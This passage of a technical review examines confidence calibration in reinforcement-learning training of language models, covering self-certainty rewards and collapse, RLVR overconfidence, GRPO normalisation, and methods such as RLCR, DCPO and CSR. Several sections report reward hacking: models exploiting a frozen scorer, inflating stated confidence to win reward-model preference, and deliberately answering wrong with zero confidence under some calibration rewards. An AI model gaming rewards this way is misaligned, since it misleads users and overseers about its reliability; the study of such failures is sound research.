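|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.004 |

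At the start, self-certainty separates right answers from wrong ones very well because nearly all wrong responses are Bs, which score lower than the right answer. Training removes the Bs first, so the remaining wrong responses are increasingly Ws, which score higher than the right answer. As a result, AUROC falls from 0.99 to almost zero, even though the ranking of the three answers never changes. A good AUROC before training therefore does not guarantee that the same score will remain a good reward. The example is artificial and shows only that such a reversal is possible.

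Lu and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in accuracy in real training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with Intuitor's reward. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on the MATH test problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In another of their comparisons, Intuitor's accuracy fell only from a peak of 69.7% to 62.7%.

For example, one problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, and then for the sum of the proper divisors of that result. An early checkpoint correctly answered 284, with a self-certainty of 93.7. The final checkpoint left 142 out of its list of 284's divisors, although it had just computed 284 ÷ 2 = 142. It checked the list repeatedly without noticing the omission and gave a wrong answer with a self-certainty of 101.6.

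### Which tokens make self-certainty useful

Lu and colleagues also found that the variance of self-certainty across the tokens of a response rose during training in all three of their models. A higher average self-certainty therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model had become more certain at the difficult steps.

To see which tokens mattered, the researchers ranked each response's tokens by self-certainty and trained separate models on different parts of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth brought quick gains and then a large decline. Rewarding a band in the middle led to a high peak. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain and ended at about 60% accuracy. A plausible reason is that the most certain tokens are mostly routine text, while the least certain ones include the steps where a solution can go wrong.

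Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), compares the whole range:

1. It sorts each response's tokens by self-certainty and averages the scores in ten windows of 100 tokens, from the most certain to the least.
2. One response beats another to the same question if it has the higher average in at least eight windows.
3. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.
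4. Training skips responses shorter than 550 tokens and questions on which all the rewards are equal.

The final SIF version of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3% across 12 benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for the best Intuitor checkpoint and 39.2% before training. SIF also beat Intuitor on the other two models.

Using less of the feedback didn't prevent collapse. When Lu and colleagues rewarded only the two most self-certain responses out of eight, accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. When they kept Intuitor's original reward but discarded 40% of responses at random, accuracy ended at 15.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results suggest that ranking responses by average self-certainty caused the collapse.

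The responses that SIF's filter kept were somewhat more accurate than average. Early in training, accuracy was 65.3% among the kept responses and 60.6% among all responses. By the end, the figures were 73.3% and 71.1%. However, the kept responses include both rewarded and unrewarded ones, so these numbers don't establish that SIF ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Conditions that favour each outcome

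The stage of training seems to matter most. Early on, low certainty often marks responses that are badly formed or confused, and discouraging them improves accuracy. In their self-certainty run, Jin and colleagues found a sign of when this benefit ends. When they switched to training on verified test results after 50 steps, the model scored 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as the 15.4% it scored without any certainty-based training. When they switched after 105 steps, it scored only 12.0%.

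The starting model must also be capable enough for its certainty to be informative. Intuitor failed to raise the near-zero accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, although it improved the version trained to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues suspect the chat format didn't suit the base model. Incomplete or confusing questions could also lead a model to assign more certainty to repetitive text than to real answers.

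Even with a suitable model, training settings can determine the outcome. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then declined, while a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ prevented the decline. Lu and colleagues used the higher rate, which may have contributed to the collapses in their runs. The effect of sampling more responses is less clear. Zhao and colleagues got higher accuracy with 14 responses per problem than with seven. In He and colleagues' runs, 16 or more responses sped up collapse under entropy and log-probability rewards, but training with the self-certainty reward stayed stable at every number tested, with little improvement.

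Neither a frozen nor a moving scorer protects the ordering by itself. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the model exploited a frozen scorer but not a moving one. However, the collapses that Jin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues observed all happened with moving scorers. RLSF's better results come from a frozen scorer used for a single round of ranking. Van Niekerk and colleagues suggest repeating this with the improved model as the scorer, but warn that doing so could reinforce confident errors and make the model drift from what people want.

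## Overconfidence when the reward is a verified answer

Models rewarded for verified answers also become more confident, including when they are wrong. Part of the overconfidence that follows certainty-based training may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general, rather than from the lack of verified answers.

The earlier example of a calibrated model, whose most common answers had shares of 0.8 and 0.4 on two sets of questions, gives a rough idea of how much the key helps. On questions with a wrong majority, which yielded no right samples, the key provides no training signal, so the shares stay where they were. Where the majority is right, its share rises to 1. If each question trains separately, the results are:

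| Training | Mean confidence | Accuracy of majority answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Majority vote, in the limit | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Answer key, in the limit | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

Rewarding answers that match the answer key also produces overconfidence, but half as much as rewarding the majority vote, and confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If some samples for the other questions were right, the key would reinforce them and make the wrong majority answer less likely. Certainty-based rewards never penalize an answer for being wrong. However, the key's correction can be rare because it requires at least one right sample. If each sample has a 2% chance of being right, 85% of groups of eight contain none.

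All this concerns the training questions. On new questions, the model has only the habits it learned from the old ones.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward concentrates probability

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* offers a proof that RLVR leads to overconfidence. For one question, the training objective is the total probability of the right responses:

J = Σ π(y), summed over right responses y

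J is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of distributions, where one response has probability 1. The paper concludes that, without an entropy bonus, any optimal model puts all its probability on one right response.

That conclusion is too strong, because a model that splits its probability evenly between ten correct derivations also reaches the maximum, J = 1. The proof shows that a collapsed optimum exists, but not that training has to end there.

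The gradient updates do favour collapse onto one right response, at least in the simplest softmax model, with a separate logit for each response and small, exact gradient steps. Each step raises the logit of a right response with probability p by ηp(1 − J), where η is the learning rate and J is the total probability of right responses, so the more probable of two right responses gains faster. Suppose one right response starts at 0.3, another at 0.2 and a wrong one at 0.5. By the time the two right responses together reach 0.99, the first has about 0.82 and the second 0.17. With further training the second tends to zero, but very slowly, because the updates shrink as J approaches 1.

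A confidence near 1 is accurate on questions the model gets right, but too high on questions it gets wrong. The paper argues that a network's logits change continuously with its input, so questions similar to the training questions also get near-certain responses. But a small change in a question can change the right answer completely.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) describes how confidence could spread from one question to another. The last layer of a language model computes the logits from a vector of features that represents the text so far. When an update to this layer reinforces a token in one context, it also raises that token's logit in any other context with a similar feature vector. The vectors are often similar. Their average cosine similarity between different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the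 same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Tomihari proves that if no two feature vectors point in opposing directions, this part of the update raises the log-probability of the sampled token more than that of any other token, in every context. Since the model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, rewarding them concentrates its distribution further. The proof covers only samples with a positive reward, but GRPO also gives negative advantages, which push the other way. Updates to earlier layers can also distinguish between contexts better. The result is therefore a reason to expect confidence to rise, but it doesn't establish by how much.

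### Confidence before and after RLVR

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* used GRPO with an answer key to train Qwen3-8B, in its mode without extended reasoning, for about 120 steps on mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, average token-level confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The table gives averages over MATH500 and two years each of AIME and AMC problems.

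| Kind of confidence | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | Before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.776 |
| Token-level | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.749 |
| Stated | Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

(Two of these averages differ from the paper's own summary, which gives an ECE of 0.248 after GRPO and an AUROC of 0.796 before it. Its figures for the separate benchmarks average to the values above.)

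ECE fell for both kinds of confidence while accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. But AUROC also fell for both, leaving stated confidence barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The paper nevertheless describes this as severe calibration loss, mainly because the positive calibration error of token-level confidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That figure is hard to interpret because it exceeds ECE. Under the paper's formula it can't, since positive calibration error adds up only some of the terms in ECE. Perhaps the calculation averaged over the overconfident answers alone, in which case the figure could rise because those answers had become more overconfident, even if there were fewer of them. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

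Results on programming tasks were better. After GRPO, AUROC rose on all three tests, and on the newer of two LiveCodeBench versions it went from 0.659 to 0.788. RLVR therefore doesn't always weaken the ordering of answers by confidence. On HumanEval+, an easier test, ECE rose slightly from 0.077 to 0.083, even though accuracy improved from 90.2% to 94.4%.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher averages than wrong ones. After training, both averages had risen and the gap had narrowed.

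A further experiment added a term αH to the objective, where H is the average token entropy. A positive α rewards the model for staying uncertain, while a negative α rewards certainty on top of the verified reward. With α = −0.001, confidence rose more and the gap narrowed more than in ordinary GRPO. Setting α to 0.001 reduced both effects, and 0.002 reduced them further. Since the model, problems and answer key stayed the same and only α changed, these results suggest that rewarding a model for its own certainty adds to the overconfidence caused by the verified reward.

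The results are distributions of log-probabilities, with no ECE or AUROC. Log-probabilities can't exceed 0, so the gap between right and wrong responses would shrink as both approached 0, even if the right ones still ranked higher.

Models can apparently become more accurate without becoming more certain. In another run, the researchers adjusted α during training to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and overtook that of the ordinary run, which had levelled off early. They attribute most of the entropy loss to tokens with positive advantages, which in RLVR are the tokens of correct answers.

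### Supervised fine-tuning with the same labels

Developers who have labels can also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict a given output by minimising −log p of that output. This treats uncertainty very differently from a right-or-wrong reward. Suppose a model must judge whether its own answer is correct, in a type of case where such answers are right 70% of the time, and let s be the probability that it replies "yes". The two objectives are:

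- supervised loss: −0.7 log s − 0.3 log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.7
- expected reward: 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1

Both use the same labels, but only the first gives the model a reason to keep its doubt.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the same training data from seven tasks. They measured token-level confidence in two ways. For multiple-choice and other classification tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of the allowed labels add up to 1. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

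| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but in the table the only measure that got worse was DPO's AUROC. With GRPO, accuracy rose by 0.024 and ECE fell by 0.028, so average confidence probably hardly changed. The developer had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a first round of such training. It does show that supervised training can remove most of the miscalibration in a model trained with reinforcement learning.

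A study from Amazon supports the same conclusion. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation. They tested each model on the same kind of data and on a related dataset, and measured confidence as the probability of the decision token, such as "B" or "Unsafe". Averaged over the 12 combinations of model size, training data and test data, ECE was 0.182 before training, 0.133 after GRPO and 0.063 after supervised fine-tuning.

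GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 cases, by 0.050 on average, while accuracy rose by 0.059. The researchers attribute the lower ECE largely to the gain in accuracy, because the confidence scores stayed clustered near 1. These models were already extremely confident before GRPO, so the training could hardly make them more confident.

To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models. Between 95% and nearly 100% of the responses had a decision token with a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong, so there were almost no cautious responses for reinforcement learning to favour.

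They then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from a different question that led to another answer. In 92% to 100% of cases, the model switched to the answer the substituted reasoning supported, and still gave it a probability close to 1. This supports Damani and colleagues' explanation that the final tokens only copy a conclusion.

The finding also complicates the comparison between training methods. The supervised models gave a label without any reasoning, so the label's probability had to reflect all their uncertainty, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Some of the difference in calibration may come from reasoning before answering rather than from the training method.

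### A fault in GRPO's normalisation

GRPO has a separate fault that can cause overconfidence even when the reward should produce good calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome that is partly random. The reward was the log of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome, which is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

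In the first experiment, 10,000 artificial questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model chose a prediction between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. With standard GRPO, it ended at 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and at 0.01 for the rest, and ECE was 0.239. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, ECE was 0.002. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, because it depends only on whether each prediction rounds to yes or no.

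Suppose the true probability of yes is 0.8 and a group contains two predictions, 0.8 and 0.9. If the outcome is yes, 0.9 earns 0.12 more than 0.8, and if it is no, 0.9 earns 0.69 less. On average, 0.9 loses by 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ −0.04, so training should favour 0.8. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the better prediction for each outcome an advantage of +1 and the other −1. The prediction of 0.9 now has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, because its rare large losses count no more than its frequent small gains. For the same reason, 0.99 has a higher average advantage than 0.9 when those two are compared.

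The fault also appeared in a real application. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B on data from laboratory experiments to predict whether switching off one gene would strongly affect a given feature of a cell. ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 with GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms without this division, also gave well-calibrated predictions, with ECEs of 0.038 and 0.040. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce calibrated confidence if the reward favors it and the algorithm doesn't distort the reward.

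This fault can't explain the overconfidence in ordinary RLVR on mathematics. Each question there has a fixed right answer, so dividing by the standard deviation changes how much the question counts but not which responses training favours.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. It uses neither an answer key nor the language model's own certainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two language models before and after preference training, one with PPO and one with DPO. They asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 after each answer. The ratings were spread out before the training and mostly near the top afterwards.

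To look for a cause of overconfidence, researchers gave reward models two copies of the same response, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The responses came from RewardBench, a test set of response pairs in which one response is marked as better. ArmoRM, a widely available reward model, preferred the high-score copy for 97% of the better responses, which could be sensible because better responses may deserve more confidence. But it also preferred the high-score copy for 87% of the worse responses.

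The effect was strong enough to change ArmoRM's choice between different responses. It normally chose the better response in 92% of pairs, but in only 41% when the better one carried a low score and the worse one a high score. The DPO-trained model, which can also serve as a reward model, preferred high scores less strongly, choosing them about 60% of the time for both kinds of response.

A language model trained against a reward model like ArmoRM can get a higher reward by stating higher confidence, regardless of the quality of its answer. The experiment covers only numerical confidence scores given on request, so a separate test would be needed to find out whether reward models prefer confident wording in general.

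### Verified and label-free rewards on the same model

In the most direct comparison, Wilson and Huang trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of mathematics problems, using the answer key for rewards in one run and majority vote in the other. The average share of samples that agreed with the majority rose almost as fast with the key as with the vote, so much of the increase didn't depend on self-reward.

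The runs differed in how much of the agreement was on wrong answers. With majority vote, the gap between the average majority share and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15. With the key, it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10, although accuracy on the training problems was nearly the same in both runs for the first 15 steps. On MATH500, the majority answer of 64 samples was right for 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after 20 steps with the vote and 84.5% after 20 steps with the key.

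This gap compares the share of the majority answer with the accuracy of all samples, including those that disagree with the majority, so it is related to overconfidence in answer frequency but isn't a calibration error. Token-level confidence may also have behaved differently, since entropy rose sharply after step 15 of the majority-vote run. And 20 steps is short, since majority-vote training collapsed after hundreds of steps in the experiments of He and colleagues.

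The two earlier comparisons between self-certainty and verified rewards, on MATH500 and on programming problems, examined only ordering, and their results disagreed. Zhang and colleagues measured ECE for label-free models but not for counterparts trained on verified answers. None of these studies reports ECE for the same starting model under both kinds of reward, so they don't establish how much extra calibration error self-reward causes.

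## Rewards that pay for calibrated confidence

When an answer key is available, the reward can depend on the model's confidence as well as its answer. Damani and colleagues' reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty for confidence that is too high or too low.

### The RLCR reward

The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of its uncertainty and a stated confidence q between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one,

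reward = z − (q − z)²

A right answer therefore earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². With p = 0.4, a stated confidence of 0.4 gives an average reward of 0.16, while a stated confidence of 1 gives −0.2. A reward that grew with certainty would favour a stated confidence of 1.

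Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of up to 0.16, and one with a 30% chance has up to 0.09. But the incentive to improve is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the maximum expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, either improvement adds 0.1.

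### When a wrong answer earns the most

The point for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 when p is 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, the highest possible, so a model that always answered this way would be perfectly calibrated but never correct.

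Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards allow it. Let p be the probability that the model is right, f(q) the reward for a right answer at confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If f and g come from a proper scoring rule, the highest expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). When that rate is negative, the model can gain by making itself less likely to be right.

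A right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence level. In a sensible reward, the reward for a right answer, f, rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong answer, g, falls, so it is enough to check this near zero confidence. RLCR just meets the condition, since both answers earn 0 there. Doubling its Brier penalty violates it, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, its best expected reward for trying becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. On those questions, the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

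The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but adding it to the correctness reward makes hacking more attractive. A right answer earns 1 + log q and a wrong one log(1 − q). At p = 0.3, stating 0.3 earns

0.3 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.7 log 0.7 = −0.31

A model that deliberately answers wrong and reports zero confidence gets a reward of 0. Giving up this way is better than trying until the model's probability of answering correctly, p, reaches about 0.65, so a question it would get right 60% of the time isn't worth attempting.

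Tan, Lin and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using a version of HotpotQA with two source texts removed at random from each question. They trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec found can stop a proper scoring reward from working.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.0% | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.529 |
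| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 41.7% | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.747 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 28.6% | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.890 |
| Correctness and log score | 9.5% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.968 |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.000 | not given |

From top to bottom, accuracy falls while every calibration measure improves. Anyone who chose among these models by ECE, Brier score or AUROC would pick one that had largely stopped answering. When a model gives up on a question and states a confidence of 0, its error is perfectly calibrated and easy to separate from correct answers.

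The model stopped attempting answers mostly where the theory predicts. With the log score, accuracy was 68% lower on the easy questions, 85% lower on the medium ones and 90% lower on the hard ones than with training on correctness alone. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, both the log score and the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy to practically zero. On the easier Big-Math set, the log score lowered accuracy by only four percentage points.

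A smaller penalty removes most of the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. When the team multiplied the log score by 0.19, a deliberate error earned a higher reward than a real attempt only if the attempt had less than about a 1.3% chance of being right. Accuracy then stayed at 41.9%.

A reward that passes the test in theory can still lead to poor accuracy in practice. One of the rewards that should be safe gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. On DeepMath-103K, the model trained with it reached 26.4% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for RLCR and 42.4% for correctness alone. For small p, its best expected reward is about p²/2, half that of RLCR, so the low accuracy may be due to weak incentives on hard questions.

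### RLCR against ordinary RLVR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question requires two paragraphs to answer, and they removed none, one or both of these before training. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of factual, scientific and mathematical questions. For comparison, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The first three columns of figures are for HotpotQA, and the last three are averages over the other sets.

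| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost less than one point of accuracy. It also did slightly better than the classifier, without needing a second model. On the other datasets, its ECE was 0.21, which is less than half that of RLVR but still a large error.

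On HotpotQA, RLCR's gain in ranking correct answers above incorrect ones is less impressive than it looks, because the RLVR model's token-level confidence already had an AUROC of 0.72. RLCR made stated confidence almost as informative and much better calibrated.

Results were similar in mathematics. After training on 15,000 Big-Math problems, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR, and accuracy was almost the same. The classifier also reached an ECE of 0.10, and it separated correct from incorrect answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

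The calibration gain comes mainly from the reward and partly from the written analysis of uncertainty. Prompting the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09 and wrote 113 tokens per response instead of 249.

RLCR also made the model's confidence in competing answers more coherent. When the model gave several different answers to one HotpotQA question, its stated confidences in them added up to about 1, as they should. On other question sets the sums still exceeded 1, though by less than with RLVR.

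The removed paragraphs may have made calibration easier to learn, because a model can detect that evidence is missing. Tan, Lin and colleagues also used the RLCR reward on the ordinary version of HotpotQA, which keeps all the evidence. ECE fell from 0.335 with a correctness-only reward to 0.123, but AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. The Brier score was 0.236, slightly worse than the 0.227 a model with the same 65% accuracy would have scored by stating 0.65 every time. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence across all answers, and the model had little ability to tell which ones were wrong.

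### Training confidence on fixed answers

Another way to prevent hacking is to keep the confidence reward from influencing the answer. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the log score without any reward for correctness:

reward = log q if the answer is right, and log(1 − q) if it is wrong

Like the Brier score, the log score is highest on average when q = p, but it penalizes confident errors much more severely. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence scores −4.6, compared with −0.98 under the Brier score, and one given with a confidence of 1 scores minus infinity. The method therefore clips confidence to keep it slightly away from 0 and 1.

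During training, the model first answers each question, and the software adds the answer to the prompt as fixed text. The model then writes its confidence as an integer from 0 to 10, and PPO updates the model only on those confidence tokens. A wrong answer with zero confidence would still earn the highest reward, but the update doesn't reinforce the answer tokens, so it can't directly teach the model to produce wrong answers.

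Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Before training, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.586. They report that training substantially improved calibration and that the improvement carried over to tasks the model hadn't trained on. Without training, answer frequency had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821 on the same questions.

Holding the answers fixed during training doesn't fully protect them, because the same network produces both the answer and the confidence. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three models with this method. The trained Mistral-7B declined to answer 34.5% of HotpotQA questions and 27.6% of those in NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. Its accuracy on NQ-Open fell from 41.9% to 19.3%. Llama's fell less, from 44.9% to 35.4%, and Qwen's hardly changed.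 They scored the trained models on one greedy answer and the untrained ones on 16 samples, but that difference is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Mistral's.

### Separate updates for answers and confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trains answers and confidence in the same run but applies separate rewards to them. Its method, called DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. For each question:

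1. The model writes eight responses, and an answer key marks each one right or wrong.
2. GRPO turns the right-or-wrong rewards into advantages and applies them only to the tokens before the marker.
3. Each response gets a target confidence, which is a weighted average of the group's accuracy and the response's own result (1 or 0).
4. The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between stated confidence and this target. GRPO turns it into separate advantages and applies them only to the confidence tokens.

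If three of eight responses are right and the target gives equal weight to the group's accuracy and the response's own result, the target is 0.69 for the right responses and 0.19 for the wrong ones. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy, and including the response's own result rewards the model for distinguishing right responses from wrong ones.

The paper argues that one combined reward can't serve both accuracy and calibration well. According to its proof, if an overconfident model tends to be more confident in right responses than in wrong ones, the update that raises its accuracy also increases its calibration error. But the proof accounts only for the resulting rise in confidence, not the rise in accuracy.

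In the idealised setting of the proof, accuracy rises at a rate of p(1 − p). Average confidence rises at that rate multiplied by the difference between average confidence in right responses and in wrong ones. This difference can't exceed 1, so confidence never rises faster than accuracy, and the gap between them doesn't widen. The case for separate updates therefore depends on the experiments.

The table compares three ways of training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. All the figures are for stated confidence.

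| Training | Accuracy, five benchmarks | ECE, five benchmarks | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | ECE, AIME 2024 | AUROC, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with answer key | 57.4% | 0.372 | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.556 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 32.8% | 0.224 | 0.823 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 41.6% | 0.188 | 0.914 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration but lost seven points of accuracy on AIME 2024, while DCPO kept its accuracy. The same happened in programming, where accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 was 32.0% with GRPO, 26.7% with RLCR and 31.4% with DCPO. RLCR's loss of accuracy is consistent with its weak incentive on hard questions, but the AIME result is noisy because the test has only 30 problems. When both models had to state their confidence, RLCR's average accuracy over the five mathematics benchmarks was less than one point below GRPO's.

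An ablation gives more direct support for separating the updates. Without the separation, DCPO's average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and its ECE doubled from 0.128 to 0.258.

DCPO's good ECE is somewhat surprising because its confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan, Lin and colleagues point out. In the example with three right answers out of eight, suppose the model can't tell which of its responses are right. Each response then has a 0.375 chance of being right, but the confidence that minimizes the average absolute difference from the targets is 0.19, the target for the wrong responses, which are the majority. With a squared difference, the best confidence would be 0.375.

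Using only the group's accuracy as the target did worse than the mixed target, with an ECE of 0.433 on AIME 2025 compared with 0.130, even though it would avoid this problem in theory. The group's accuracy is the same for all responses to a question, so it doesn't train the model to lower its confidence in the wrong ones.

### Rewarding agreement only among right answers

RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and DCPO train the confidence a model states. Yu and colleagues found that this stated confidence can be unstable. A Llama model trained with RLCR often stated different confidences when it gave the same answer to the same question. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), instead trains how often the model's samples agree, so that agreement better indicates correctness.

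For each question the model writes eight responses, and a judge decides which answers are right and which mean the same thing. If a is the share of the other seven responses that agree with a given response, then

reward = 1 + λa for a right answer, and λ(1 − a) for a wrong one

The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose λ = 0.8 and, of eight responses, three are right, four share a wrong answer and one has a different wrong answer. Each right response earns 1 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 1.23, each of the four matching errors earns 0.8 × 4/7 = 0.46, and the lone error earns 0.8. Under majority vote, the four matching errors would have earned the full reward and the right responses nothing.

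The rising weight creates a problem on hard questions. With λ = 1.2, a right answer that no other response shares earns 1, while a unique wrong answer earns 1.2. The right answer earns more only if at least two of the other seven responses agree with it. Late in training, the reward can therefore discourage rare right answers, which are the most important to reinforce for a model to solve harder questions.

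Yu and colleagues measure confidence after training by sampling 16 responses, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy of the group shares. Confidence is exp(−entropy), which is 1 when all responses agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two answers. This measure is closely related to answer frequency, but the two can differ. A split of 12 to 4 gives a confidence of 0.57 and a frequency of 0.75 for the leading answer.

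The team trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without supporting paragraphs. The table gives ECE and then AUROC, averaged over HotpotQA and three other question sets.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.201 / 0.743 |
| RLVR | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.206 / 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.133 / 0.802 |
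| RLCR | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.184 / 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

The comparison between CSR and RLVR is the fairest, because both use the same measure of confidence. CSR lowered ECE and raised AUROC on all three models, and its average accuracy was within two points of RLVR's. The comparison with RLCR and Rewarding Doubt gives CSR an advantage, because its confidence draws on 16 samples, while theirs is a number the model states once with a single answer.

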